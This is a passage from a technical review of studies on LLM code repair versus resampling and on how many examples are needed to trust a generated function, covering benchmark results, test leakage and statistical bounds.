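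In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared repairing failed functions with generating new ones, using Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS. They allowed both methods the same number of functions, counting each first draft and each repair as one. They checked the repairs with the same tests they had used to give the models feedback, so the results show how often repairs pass the visible examples.

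The gains were small and depended on how the system divided its attempts between drafts and repairs. When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts for an APPS problem and repaired each failed draft once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh functions. When it wrote two drafts and made ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh functions. GPT-4's largest gain on APPS was 8%, and GPT-3.5 gained slightly there only when it started from many drafts. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10% and GPT-3.5 up to 3%. The overall pattern was the same when the comparison counted all the text generated, including the diagnoses.

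The number of drafts matters because some are much easier to repair than others. Suppose every draft has failed, half of them are beyond repair, and each repair of the others succeeds 40% of the time. Trying one repair on each of ten drafts then fails to produce a passing function 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Trying ten repairs on each of two drafts fails 25% of the time, despite using twice as many repairs, because both drafts may be beyond repair.

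Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor diagnoses held the models back, so they had stronger models write the diagnoses. Code Llama received diagnoses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 received them from GPT-4. In every case, this beat both resampling and the weaker model's own repairs, whatever the number of attempts. The comparison doesn't account for the stronger model's higher price, and a user with access to GPT-4 could have asked it to write the function in the first place.

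Sixteen participants also explained what was wrong with 40 programs that GPT-4 had written. Each program had two explanations from people and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation.

| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed, person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
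| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Only two of the people's 80 explanations contained code or pseudocode, so they had not simply written the repair themselves. Seven of their explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. People also suggested large changes somewhat more often, and seven of their explanations expressed uncertainty, compared with none of GPT-4's.

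All three models are now long out of date. Arimbur repeated the comparison on HumanEval with four open models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Up to five attempts with repair | Five fresh functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair did at least as well as resampling for every model except the smallest, but the differences were only four to six tasks out of 164. The methods also differed in their settings, since repair ran without added randomness and resampling used a good deal of it. Repair used about half as much text with the larger models, partly because it stopped once a function passed, while resampling always produced five functions.

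In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on each of 378 simple Python tasks. Verma used the same degree of randomness for all retries and varied only the prompt.

| Contents of the retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also the failed function and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
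| Also the failing input and both outputs | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Also an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did worse when they saw their own failed function, and adding the failing pair had no effect that Verma could distinguish from chance. At 7B, none of the differences was significant. For the smallest model, repair with the failing pair appears to have gained 12 points over a single attempt, but it scored 6 points lower than resampling.

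Verma attributes the harm to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the failed function. With that function in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Adding two correct functions from other tasks had no measurable effect, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the result. The harm was greatest for models whose first attempts were worst, so anchoring may matter little for a strong model, whose failed function is often nearly right. The harm also appeared in another model family, DeepSeek-Coder.

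Adnan and Kuhn tested larger models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on tasks that five rounds of ordinary repair had failed to solve. They gave each model up to six more calls, either to write fresh functions (resampling) or to run a new repair loop that included a trace. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the loop with traces solved 299 of the 1,014 remaining cases and resampling solved 227. (The paper gives the loop's success rate as 26.7%, but 299 of 1,014 is 29.5%.) The loop's advantage was larger for the 72B model (58 cases to 34) than for the 7B model (93 to 84). A capable model that starts again often writes the same wrong function, so new information helps it more.

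On contest problems from LiveCodeBench, resampling solved slightly more cases than traces did, 29 of 449 compared with 22. The difference could have been chance, but traces also gave almost no benefit on the public tests, where the model could see the failing input. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that contest programs more often fail because the whole method is wrong, which the model cannot learn from a trace, but they did not classify the faults to check this. On BigCodeBench, a trace of one failing example worked better than traces of all the failing examples, which solved only 261 cases.

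These results favour writing several drafts and repairing each once or twice. Repair is most promising when the function is nearly right, and resampling when the model has misunderstood the problem. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of 2026.

### Does a failing test help newer models?

In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested repair on much newer models. They collected 173 faulty programs that models had written for 76 mostly hard contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The repairing model was always told that the program was wrong. In one condition it received no test, in another a test meant to expose the fault, and in the third it first wrote such a test itself. A repair counted only if it passed all the official tests. The first column below shows how many of the same problems each model solved by writing one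 function from scratch.

| Model | Fresh function | Repair, no test | Repair, supplied test | Repair, own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 45.7% | 48.1% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.9% | 86.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6% | 80.4% | 78.6% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 48.7% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.4% | 45.2% | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 69.7% | 59.6% | 69.6% |
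| GPT-5.2-Codex | 71.1% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 63.5% | 57.3% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 73.9% | 70.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 44.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 46.0% | 19.9% | 11.9% | 14.1% |
| Mean | 60.4% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 51.8% |

On average, tests made repair worse, and no form of repair did better than writing a new function. But the models differed widely. GPT-5 mini did better with either kind of test, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 points lower when it had to write its own tests.

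Models had also written the supplied tests, so these tests are not equivalent to a user's examples. About a quarter had an invalid input or the wrong expected output, and only 56% exposed the fault.

Bad tests do not fully explain the result. When both the supplied test and the model's own test were valid, Bansal and colleagues found that 63.9% of repairs succeeded with no test, 57.8% with the supplied test and 64.2% with the model's own. The supplied-test condition most closely matches a user who has one correct failing example, and its success rate was lower than with no test. The model may have concentrated on the input it was shown and missed other inputs with the same fault, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The researchers ran each condition only once.

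In *FeedbackEval*, showing the model the failing tests raised repair success by about five points over telling it only that the code was wrong. Those tests came from the set used to judge the repair, so fixing the reported failures counted directly towards success. In *VIBEPASS*, the model saw one test and had to pass many others.

### Repairs judged on unseen tables

Earlier repair systems also tended to use the same tests for feedback and for judging repairs. *Repairing Bugs in Python Assignments Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Cambronero and colleagues, 2022) describes MMAPR, which used OpenAI's Codex model to correct students' programs. It first repaired code that Python could not parse. It then gave Codex the program, the assignment and the instructor's input-output tests in various combinations, asked for up to ten candidates per prompt, and discarded those that failed a test.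 If several candidates were left, it returned the one that changed the student's program least. MMAPR repaired 86.7% of 286 programs, compared with 67.1% for a combination of two earlier tools. The figure rose to 96.5% when the prompt included other students' corrections of programs that had failed similar tests. But these figures count a program as repaired if it passed the visible tests. Preferring small changes helps students follow the correction, but a very small change can still special-case the tests.

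In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) gave GPT-4o an example of a table before and after a transformation, asked for a function that performs the transformation, and judged it by its output on a different table. They compared three methods. In the first, GPT-4o wrote one function and had no chance to repair it. In the other two, the system ran the function on the example table and prompted GPT-4o to repair it if the output was wrong. One of these repair methods showed GPT-4o its code, the output and the expected output. The other also had a second copy of GPT-4o list the errors. They tried all three methods with and without a list of helper operations for rearranging tables.

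| Prompt | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Repeated attempts with a separate diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example table only | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.846 |
| With helper operations | 0.766 | 0.827 | 0.811 |

These scores give partial credit. Zhang and Park calculated the share of correct cells in each row, averaged those shares within each dataset, and took a weighted average across datasets. A function that gets four of five columns right in every row scores 0.8, even though no row is fully correct. The scores therefore don't show how many functions were correct, and an improvement could mean more correct functions or smaller errors in wrong ones. Each figure also comes from a single run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

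The 0.786 is also inconsistent with the five dataset scores behind it, which range from 0.813 to 0.876, because a weighted average cannot be lower than every number in it. At least one published figure must be wrong, so the apparent drop from 0.797 to 0.786 is not evidence that repeated attempts do harm. The other three comparisons with a single attempt favour repair by 4.5 to 6.1 points. This is weak evidence that repair helps on unseen tables, and without a resampling condition we cannot tell whether extra attempts alone would have done as well.

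In one of the failed tasks, the function had to collect the last entry of each row into a single row. The rows of the example table happened to be numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, and GPT-4o's function used these numbers as positions in the output. The function crashed on the unseen table, whose rows were numbered 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. It had reproduced the example, so the repair loop had no failure to fix.

### Where the loop breaks

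Even when an example fails, the diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair. Dai and colleagues describe a program that checked digital signatures but passed too many arguments to another function. A model without access to the correct solution wrote a detailed diagnosis that raised several other concerns, including how the code imported its key. The repairing model then produced a more complicated program that handled more kinds of error but still passed too many arguments. The plain test report, which identified the mismatch, led to a correct repair.

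A repair can also make a function fail examples it used to pass. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiments, 7% of repair attempts on BigCodeBench left the function passing fewer tests than before. On HumanEval the figure was 11% with ordinary feedback and 14% with a trace, which led the models to make larger changes. Re-running every example after a repair shows whether it broke anything, and the system can then go back to the earlier version if it did.

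Some repair loops keep changing the code without getting closer to a correct program. On one HumanEval task, Arimbur saw Llama 4 Maverick's function return a wrong output, then fail on an undefined name, then return wrong outputs twice more, and finally run out of time. Other loops barely change the code. With ordinary feedback on BigCodeBench, 28% of the repairs in Adnan and Kuhn's study were identical to the code they were meant to fix. Adding a trace reduced this to 8%. Verma found that without randomness, the small models returned exactly the same program every time, which leads to the same failure and the same prompt in the next round. Starting again can break the cycle. On BigCodeBench, resampling solved 227 cases after five repairs had failed.

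## How many randomly chosen examples are enough

Suppose a function has an error rate of e. If the user picks one of the relevant inputs at random and writes down the correct output, the function passes this example with probability 1 − e. If the user picks m inputs independently, it passes all of them with probability

(1 − e)^m

To have a 95% chance of exposing a function that is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, the user needs enough randomly chosen examples to reduce its chance of passing them all to 5%. That takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e) examples, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small e, this is about 3/e.

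### Five wrong functions

In the three-integer task from Fu and colleagues, a computer can count the triples on which each wrong function disagrees with the target. The table treats all 9,261 triples as equally likely.

| Function | Triples it gets wrong | Error rate | Chance of passing 5 random examples | Random examples for a 95% chance of exposing it | One example that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
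| Always false | 231 | 2.5% | 88% | 119 | f(1, 2, 3) = true |
| Any one of the three is the sum of the other two | 400 | 4.3% | 80% | 68 | f(5, 2, 3) = false |
| First is 1 | 632 | 6.8% | 70% | 43 | f(1, 2, 5) = false |
| Increasing | 1,381 | 14.9% | 45% | 19 | f(2, 3, 4) = false |
| First two add up to no more than the third | 1,540 | 16.6% | 40% | 17 | f(1, 2, 5) = false |

"Always false" ignores its input, yet it is the hardest of the five to expose at random, because it is wrong only on the 231 triples whose third integer is the sum of the first two. A user drawing triples at random would need about 40 draws on average to find one of these, but would catch the function immediately by deliberately including a case where the answer should be true.

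The error rate also depends on which inputs matter. Suppose the integers come from receipts, and the total is right on half of them. A program that always returns false is then wrong on half the receipts, and five random receipts have a 97% chance of exposing it.

The same calculation can be used in reverse to find which error rates would have made it unlikely for a function to pass m random examples. A function wrong on more than 45% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing five random examples, so five passes are good evidence only against error rates above 45%. Thirty passes lower that threshold to just under 10%, but lowering it to 1% takes 299. Chan and Cotterell point out that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/e because inputs are drawn at random, and their own algorithm avoids much of this growth by choosing which inputs to ask about.

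### Many candidates

A system that generates many functions and returns one that passes has more chances to be fooled. Suppose a model has written K functions before anyone draws the examples. Each function with an error rate above e passes with probability at most (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). The probability that at least one such function passes is therefore at most K × exp(−em). To keep this below a chosen risk d, the user needs

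m ≥ (ln K + ln(1/d)) / e

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* credits this standard result to Valiant's 1984 work. For an error rate of 10% and a risk of 5%, the result requires 30 examples for one function, 77 for 100 functions and 123 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates, K, adds only about 23 examples, because the number required grows with the logarithm of K. The guarantee covers all K functions at once, so the system can use any rule to choose among those that pass.

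### When the model has seen the examples

The candidates have to be independent of the examples. This is true if the model wrote the candidates from a description alone, but not if a repair loop showed it which examples its code failed.

Suppose the user checks "always false" on 119 random triples, and it fails on three of them. Given the three failures, the model adds an `if` statement for each. The repaired function is still wrong on 228 triples, so its error rate has barely changed. If someone had written this function before the user drew the examples, it would have had about a 5% chance of passing all 119, but it is certain to pass because the model wrote it to fit them.

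The guarantee holds again if K counts every function the model could have written in response to any set of examples. With K set to 2^9261, the number of possible functions on triples, the formula gives about 64,000 examples, seven times the number of triples.

A better way is to limit how much information about the examples reaches the model. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied analysts who choose each new hypothesis after seeing how the last one did on the same data. They showed that k bits of feedback in total multiply the probability of being fooled by at most 2^k. This is because k bits can take only 2^k values, so the analyst can end up in at most 2^k situations, and the union bound applies to these as it does to K candidates.

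A repair loop could hide its examples from the model and tell it only one bit per round, such as whether the latest version passed more of them than the previous one. After ten such yes-or-no answers, the model's next function is one of at most 1,024 possibilities. Keeping the risk at 5% that a function wrong on at least 10% of inputs passes every example then takes 100 examples, compared with 30 for a single function fixed in advance.

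Even fewer examples are needed if the one bit is whether the function passed every example and the loop stops at the first pass. The model then makes a repair only when every earlier version has failed, so the answers before any given repair are always the same. With up to ten repairs, the model can produce at most eleven different functions, and 54 examples are enough. SparseValidate, one of Dwork and colleagues' methods, uses the similar fact that answers that rarely vary contain little information about the data.

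Showing the model a failed example reveals much more than one bit. In the three-integer task, the failing input could be any of 9,261 triples. If the loop makes three repairs and reveals one failed triple before each, there are about 9,261³ possible histories, and the formula requires 304 examples. A guarantee is therefore still possible if the loop checks the function on hundreds of examples and reveals only three, but revealing three of only five examples leaves no useful guarantee.

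The same problem arises in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and see a score on held-out data each time. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) note that entrants may begin to overfit those data. According to Dwork and colleagues, Blum and Hardt's method for keeping the leaderboard accurate relies on the same kind of counting.

These calculations assume that any randomness in the model's output is independent of the examples. They also count everything the model sees, so if a loop puts the original examples in the first prompt, it has already disclosed them.

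### Counting by length

Another approach allows the model to see every example, but makes the guarantee weaker for longer programs. There are at most A^L programs of L characters over an alphabet of A characters. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* applies the bound for K candidates to each length separately and divides the risk d among the lengths. With probability at least 1 − d, every program of length L that passes all m random examples then satisfies

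error rate ≤ (L ln A + ln(2L²/d)) / m

Because this holds for all programs at once, it doesn't matter how the model found the one it returned. But the numerator is large even for very short programs. The target in the three-integer task can be as short as `a+b==c`, which has six characters. With an alphabet of 128 characters and a risk of 5%, the numerator is 36.4. After five examples, the bound on the error rate is 728%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The bound first drops below 100% at 37 examples and reaches 10% at 364.

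The length bound penalises special-casing heavily. A line such as `if (a, b, c) == (2, 3, 4): return False` has 39 characters and adds about 189 to the numerator, while the example it stores adds 1 to the denominator. A function that stores all its examples this way never gets a useful bound, no matter how many examples it passes.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the bound for programs measured in bits. A program of b bits that fits all n examples has an error rate of at most (b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n. The encoding must make the values 2^(−b) sum to at most 1 over all programs, so that they can serve as prior probabilities. Each extra bit halves a program's prior probability.

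### Counting by prior probability

Length is a crude measure of how likely a program is, and Chan and Cotterell give the bound for any prior p⁰:

error rate of f ≤ (ln(1/p⁰(f)) + ln(1/d)) / N

Here N is the number of random inputs on which f agrees with the target. The proof divides the total risk d among the programs in proportion to their prior probabilities, so program f gets d × p⁰(f). If f's error rate is above the bound, f passes N random examples with probability at most d × p⁰(f). The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the probability that at least one program passes with an error rate above its bound is at most d.

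A program with a high prior probability gets a larger share of the risk, so it needs fewer examples. If K programs each have probability 1/K, the result is the earlier formula for K candidates. The table uses a risk of 5%.

| Prior probability of the returned program | Bound on its error rate after 5 examples | Examples needed for a bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30 |
| 1/2 | 74% | 37 |
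| 1/100 | none | 77 |
| 1/1,000,000 | none | 169 |
| By length, for `a+b==c` | none | 364 |

The bound in the first row is looser than the 45% calculated earlier because it replaces (1 − e)^m with the simpler exp(−em). By either calculation, five examples guarantee very little, even for a function that was the only candidate from the start.

The prior has to be fixed before anyone sees the examples. Otherwise a user could take a lookup function that passes 100 examples, decide it was the obvious candidate all along, give it a prior probability of 1 and conclude that its error rate is at most 3%. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If the prompt contains the examples, the probability the model gives a program already depends on them, so that probability can't serve as the prior for a test on the same examples.

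### Why five examples can still be enough

People often get correct functions after checking only a handful of examples. This is consistent with the bounds, which have to hold however bad the model is. If the model is usually right, passing a few examples is much stronger evidence that a function is correct.

Suppose a model reads only the description and writes a correct function 70% of the time, and each function is checked on five random examples. Whatever mistakes the wrong functions make, the average error rate of the functions that pass is at most 2.5%. This is because wrong functions with high error rates rarely pass, and those with low error rates add little to the average. The average is highest when every wrong function has an error rate of about 19%, which lets it pass 35% of the time. In that case, 87% of passing functions are correct.

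If the model is right only 5% of the time, the average error rate of passing functions can reach 24%. Neither average guarantees the error rate of any particular function, and both require knowing the model's success rate. That rate should be estimated from the model's record on similar tasks. The model's own probabilities are a poor substitute, because Chan and Cotterell found them overconfident when models had to infer functions from examples.

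A clear description usually makes the success rate high because it rules out candidates such as "increasing", so the examples mainly catch coding mistakes. With only examples to go on, the model may try "increasing" first, and five random examples fail to rule it out 45% of the time.

### Rules recovered from 200 examples

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* tested how well a model can find the right function without a description of it. The model received examples and the form of the inputs, with instructions to write a concise Python function that fits the examples. There were 13 tasks, each with true/false answers, and the main results used inputs of length 100. In several tasks, the input was a string of zeros and ones, and the answer depended on whether the number of ones was odd. In some of these, only the ones in three or ten secret positions counted. In other tasks, the answer depended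 on whether a string contained a fixed pattern, read the same backwards or had balanced brackets, or whether a 100-digit number was prime. True and false were equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

The researchers drew 200 labelled examples at random for each task and showed the model half of them. The model proposed up to five programs. The system ran these programs on the other half and returned the one with the fewest errors, without showing the model any of the results. The final score was that program's accuracy on 10,000 further inputs.

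With tools for running code, GPT-5-Thinking scored 100% on ten of the 13 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on eight. Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking scored 100% on only one task, counting all the ones in the string. With tools, the model could test its ideas on the visible examples and revise them before proposing a program, so it was in effect repairing its own code. In one attempt at the prime-number task, it began with simple rules about digits, moved on to remainders, and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to check whether a large number is prime.

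The formula for K candidates applies to the held-out second half of the examples because the model never saw them. With five candidates and a risk of 5%, a program that passes all 100 has an error rate of at most 4.6%. The bound published with the method also covers programs that make some mistakes on the held-out half, but it is much looser. With the same numbers, it allows the returned program's error rate to be up to 35 percentage points higher than a good proposal's.

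The comparison methods did much worse. Neural networks with one to two billion parameters, trained from scratch or fine-tuned on the same 200 examples, scored between 48.6% and 54.3% on the tasks that counted ones. Standard statistical methods did better on a few tasks, and one reached 87% at recognising palindromes. GPT-5-Thinking with tools, when asked to predict the answers instead of returning a program, scored 99% on the task that counted all the ones but 51% on both pattern tasks. A network with 75 million parameters, trained on 100,000 examples of the ten-position task, fitted almost all of them but scored 50.7% on new inputs. The length bound guarantees an accuracy above 99% for a short program that fits that many examples, but not for this network, because it has no such short description.

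The model's approach also needs enough examples. The researchers varied the number on three tasks:

| Examples in total | Ones in ten secret positions | Prime numbers | Cellular automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.3% | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third task is to update every digit of the string according to its neighbours and then determine whether the number of ones is odd. With ten examples, the returned programs fitted all ten but did no better than guessing on new inputs.

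The number of possible rules explains the failure on the ten-position task. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100. Each true/false answer rules out about half of the rules that remain, so ten answers still leave about 17 billion. Any two of these rules disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a wrong choice is no better than guessing. The formula (1 − e)^m, with e = 0.5, shows that 49 examples would single out the right rule with at least 95% probability if the model considered only rules of this kind.

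With 200 examples, the length bound gave no guarantee on any of the three tasks, although every returned program was correct. The bound is for the worst case, and the model found these rules with far fewer examples than the bound requires because it already gave them relatively high probability.

The failures fit this explanation. Adding 47 to a number before testing whether it is prime makes the program only slightly longer, but GPT-5-Thinking's accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. Five rewordings of the prompt gave between 77.9% and 86.7%. On a task about the connected parts of a network, the model reached 96.9%. The last task was to decide whether the output of SHA-256, a function designed to produce output that looks random, contained an odd number of ones. The model scored 50.1%. A short program solves this task too, but the examples don't help the model find it, and a program that is nearly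 right fits them no better than a random one. A user would have noticed this failure, since a program that is wrong half the time would also fail about half of the held-out examples.

Few users would write out 200 examples. The experiment better fits someone who has a table of past inputs and outputs but no longer has the program that produced them.

### Examples that are not random

All of these guarantees require examples drawn at random from the inputs that matter, but users rarely choose them that way. They type the cases that come to mind or copy the first few rows of a spreadsheet. If the sheet is sorted by date or country, its first five rows may be so similar that they are little more useful than one. A user with a full column of inputs can do better by picking rows at random and writing their outputs.

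Passing random examples also doesn't guarantee that a function works on inputs outside the range they were drawn from. A function that passes 300 random triples of numbers between 0 and 20 might still fail on negative numbers. Chan and Cotterell saw a version of this problem when they judged programs with a tool that searches for counterexamples. The tool can find a failing input that their random draws would almost never have produced, and that failure counts against a program even if its error rate is tiny.

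A program can still work outside the range of its examples if it expresses the right rule. In another part of the experiment in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, all 200 examples had inputs of length 10, while the test inputs were up to 100 long. The trained networks' accuracy fell to about 50% on the longer inputs. On the pattern task and the task with three secret positions, GPT-5-Thinking wrote programs that worked at every length. None of the bounds could have predicted this, because the examples included no long inputs.

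## What changes when more, or better chosen, examples are given

An extra example may rule out a wrong function that passed the others. Including it in the prompt may also help the model write a correct function. The calculations for random examples cover only the first effect. Only experiments can show how much models learn from extra examples, and Fu and colleagues measured this in the study that included the three-integer task.

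### Three examples or ten

The 172 target functions came from HumanEval (148) and the educational coding game CodeHunt (24). GPT-4o-mini and five open models with about seven billion parameters each tried to write every function in C# from examples alone. The first prompt contained 3, 5, 7 or 10 random examples. If the code fitted all of them but failed on other inputs, the model received new counterexamples, usually as many as it had started with, and revised its code. This could go on for five rounds. An attempt failed as soon as the code contradicted any example the model had seen.

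GPT-4o-mini, the best of the six, had these results:

| Examples per round | Fits the first examples, pass@1 | Fits the first examples, pass@10 | Matches the target, pass@1 | Matches the target, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

With ten examples instead of three, GPT-4o-mini wrote fewer functions that fitted them all, but it found the correct function about as often. The extra examples ruled out some wrong functions, so the share of fitting attempts that produced a correct function rose from about 52% (0.16/0.31) to about 59%.

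With three examples, Llama-2's pass@10 was 0.33 for fitting the examples and 0.03 for matching the target. The gap arose partly because Llama-2 often wrote one `if` statement per example, which produces code that fits the given examples but fails the later checks. DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma wrote much less code of this kind.

Counterexamples did little for any of the models. GPT-4o-mini achieved about 90% of its successes within the first two rounds. For most of the open models, all the rounds after the first together added at most ten successes in 860 runs. This was partly because the experiment's rules allowed a model only one chance to fit a new counterexample along with all the old examples. Models most often failed by contradicting one of these examples. An ordinary repair loop would have reported the failure and let the model try again.

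The choice of starting examples sometimes mattered more than their number. Each function had five random starting sets. For most functions, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder scored about the same with all five. For a smaller group, the variance in pass@5 was between 0.15 and 0.2, roughly what results when a model always succeeds with one set and never with the other four, or the reverse. Fu and colleagues also compared sets with and without a particular example. The difference in score was usually near zero, but it was around 0.25 for many examples and above 0.4 for about ten. With so few sets per function, some of these large differences could be due to chance, and the study doesn't establish what makes an example helpful.

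All six models are small and old. The nearest test of stronger ones is *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, most of them from the harder APPS collection. The model starts with ten examples and no description of the function. It can then choose inputs and get the target function's outputs, up to 30 examples in all, and can twice submit a function to a checker that searches for a counterexample. The final function counts as correct if the checker finds none. Of 18 models, o3-mini did best with 52.7%, followed by o1-mini with 47.7% and DeepSeek-R1 with 41.3%. GPT-4o reached 28.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 13.7%. The stronger models also used fewer examples, with o3-mini averaging 16 per function and the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, averaging 29.

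Those models are also out of date, and a current one can make good use of extra examples, as GPT-5-Thinking did with 200 of them in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. Ten examples were too few to reveal the rule in that paper. For a simple HumanEval function, though, three may already suggest the pattern, and seven more of the same kind would then add little.

### Adding a few words

Fu and colleagues got a much larger improvement by also describing the function in words. They tried both full descriptions and keywords that gave only a general idea of the function, such as "Arithmetic Operation" for one that adds 17. The table shows pass@5 with three examples per round.

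| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, fits the examples | GPT-4o-mini, matches the target | Llama-2, fits the examples | Llama-2, matches the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Examples and keywords | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Examples and full description | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Increasing the number of examples from three to ten changed GPT-4o-mini's pass@5 on the target function by no more than 0.01, while adding a keyword or two raised it by 0.19. With a full description, the gap between fitting the examples and matching the target almost disappeared, so for this model, passing the examples became good evidence that the function was correct.

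Function names have a similar effect on stronger models. Wei and colleagues ran CodeARC once with names such as `is_palindrome` and once with every function called `solution`. The real names raised the success rate of all 18 models by 5 to 13 points.

A few functions, however, were easier to infer from examples than from their descriptions, usually because the description was confusing and the relationship between input and output was simple. Fu and colleagues cite HumanEval's task 41, whose description is a story about two groups of n cars driving towards each other. The function must return the number of collisions, which is n squared.

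Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, gave GPT-4o up to ten examples of each of 100 functions that transform lists of numbers. GPT-4o wrote 64 possible rules in plain language, condensed them to eight, turned those into programs and repaired the ones that failed. The resulting programs gave the right output on the next example 48.7% of the time, compared with 35.9% when GPT-4o wrote a single program directly and 52.1% for people. Both people and the longer method solved steadily more functions as the number of examples grew. But the longer method could take 257 calls to the model per task, so some of its advantage may come from having more attempts.

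Success in the study depended heavily on finding the right rule. Among trials where a program fitted all the examples, the best programs also got the next example right about 96% of the time if at least one of the 64 rules was correct, but only 29% of the time if none was. Trials with very few examples explain part of this difference, since the right rule is then hard to guess and many wrong programs fit. When none of the rules was correct, repair produced a program that fitted all the examples in only 4.3% of cases. One new example is also a lenient test, because a model that compared the successful programs with the true rules classified 45.4% of them as wrong.

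### Showing the model its tests

In everyday use, the model is given a description as well as examples. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, studied this case using the 148 hardest tasks of BigCodeBench, which have 854 tests in total. Five models wrote code from a short description with no tests in the prompt, with about half of each task's tests (typically two or three), or with all of them. In two further versions, the prompt included the tests and an instruction not to use them to write the code. The table gives pass@1 on the complete set of tests.

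| Model | No tests | Half | Half, "do not use" | All | All, "do not use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 41.2% | 40.5% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 39.9% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 29.7% | 31.1% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 27.0% | 37.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 37.8% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

When the prompt contains all the tests, the large gains show only that the models got better at passing tests they had seen. The results with half the tests are more informative, because a function also had to pass two or three tests the model had not seen. For every model, seeing half the tests produced 60% to 64% of the gain from seeing all of them.

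That still doesn't prove that the code improved on the hidden half. A function that failed only one of the visible tests would pass the whole set once the model fixed that fault. Separate pass rates for visible and hidden tests would settle the question, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues report only combined figures. With all the tests in the prompt, each model passed 213 to 230 tests that it had failed without them, and failed 32 to 49 that it had passed.

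Many of the gains came from tests that supplied details the description had left out. One task asked for data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, every model wrote code that treated a local file as an ordinary path. The tests used addresses beginning with `file://`, and models that saw them wrote code for that form. In another task, the tests required an exact error message that no one could have guessed. Supplying such details is a legitimate use of examples, but code that handles only `file://` addresses would fail for a user who types an ordinary path.

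Extra tests could also mislead the model. One function had to raise an error if its data on countries was missing. OpenCoder wrote it correctly when given half of the tests. When given all of them, its code replaced missing data with an empty list of countries, a structure that appeared in one of the added tests, so the function no longer raised the error.

Telling the models not to use the tests had almost no effect on their scores, although Phi-4 and Ministral changed their code less. With all the tests visible, these two models added about 30 lines on average to the code they had written without tests, but only about 9 when told not to use them. They passed just as often, so the smaller changes must have used most of the information in the tests. Anyone who wants to keep a few examples as hidden tests therefore has to leave them out of the prompt.

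### Three examples against five wrong functions

Carefully chosen examples can replace a large number of random ones. The table below covers the five wrong functions from the earlier calculation, including the one that always returns false, which took 119 random examples to expose reliably. A 1 means the function fails the example.

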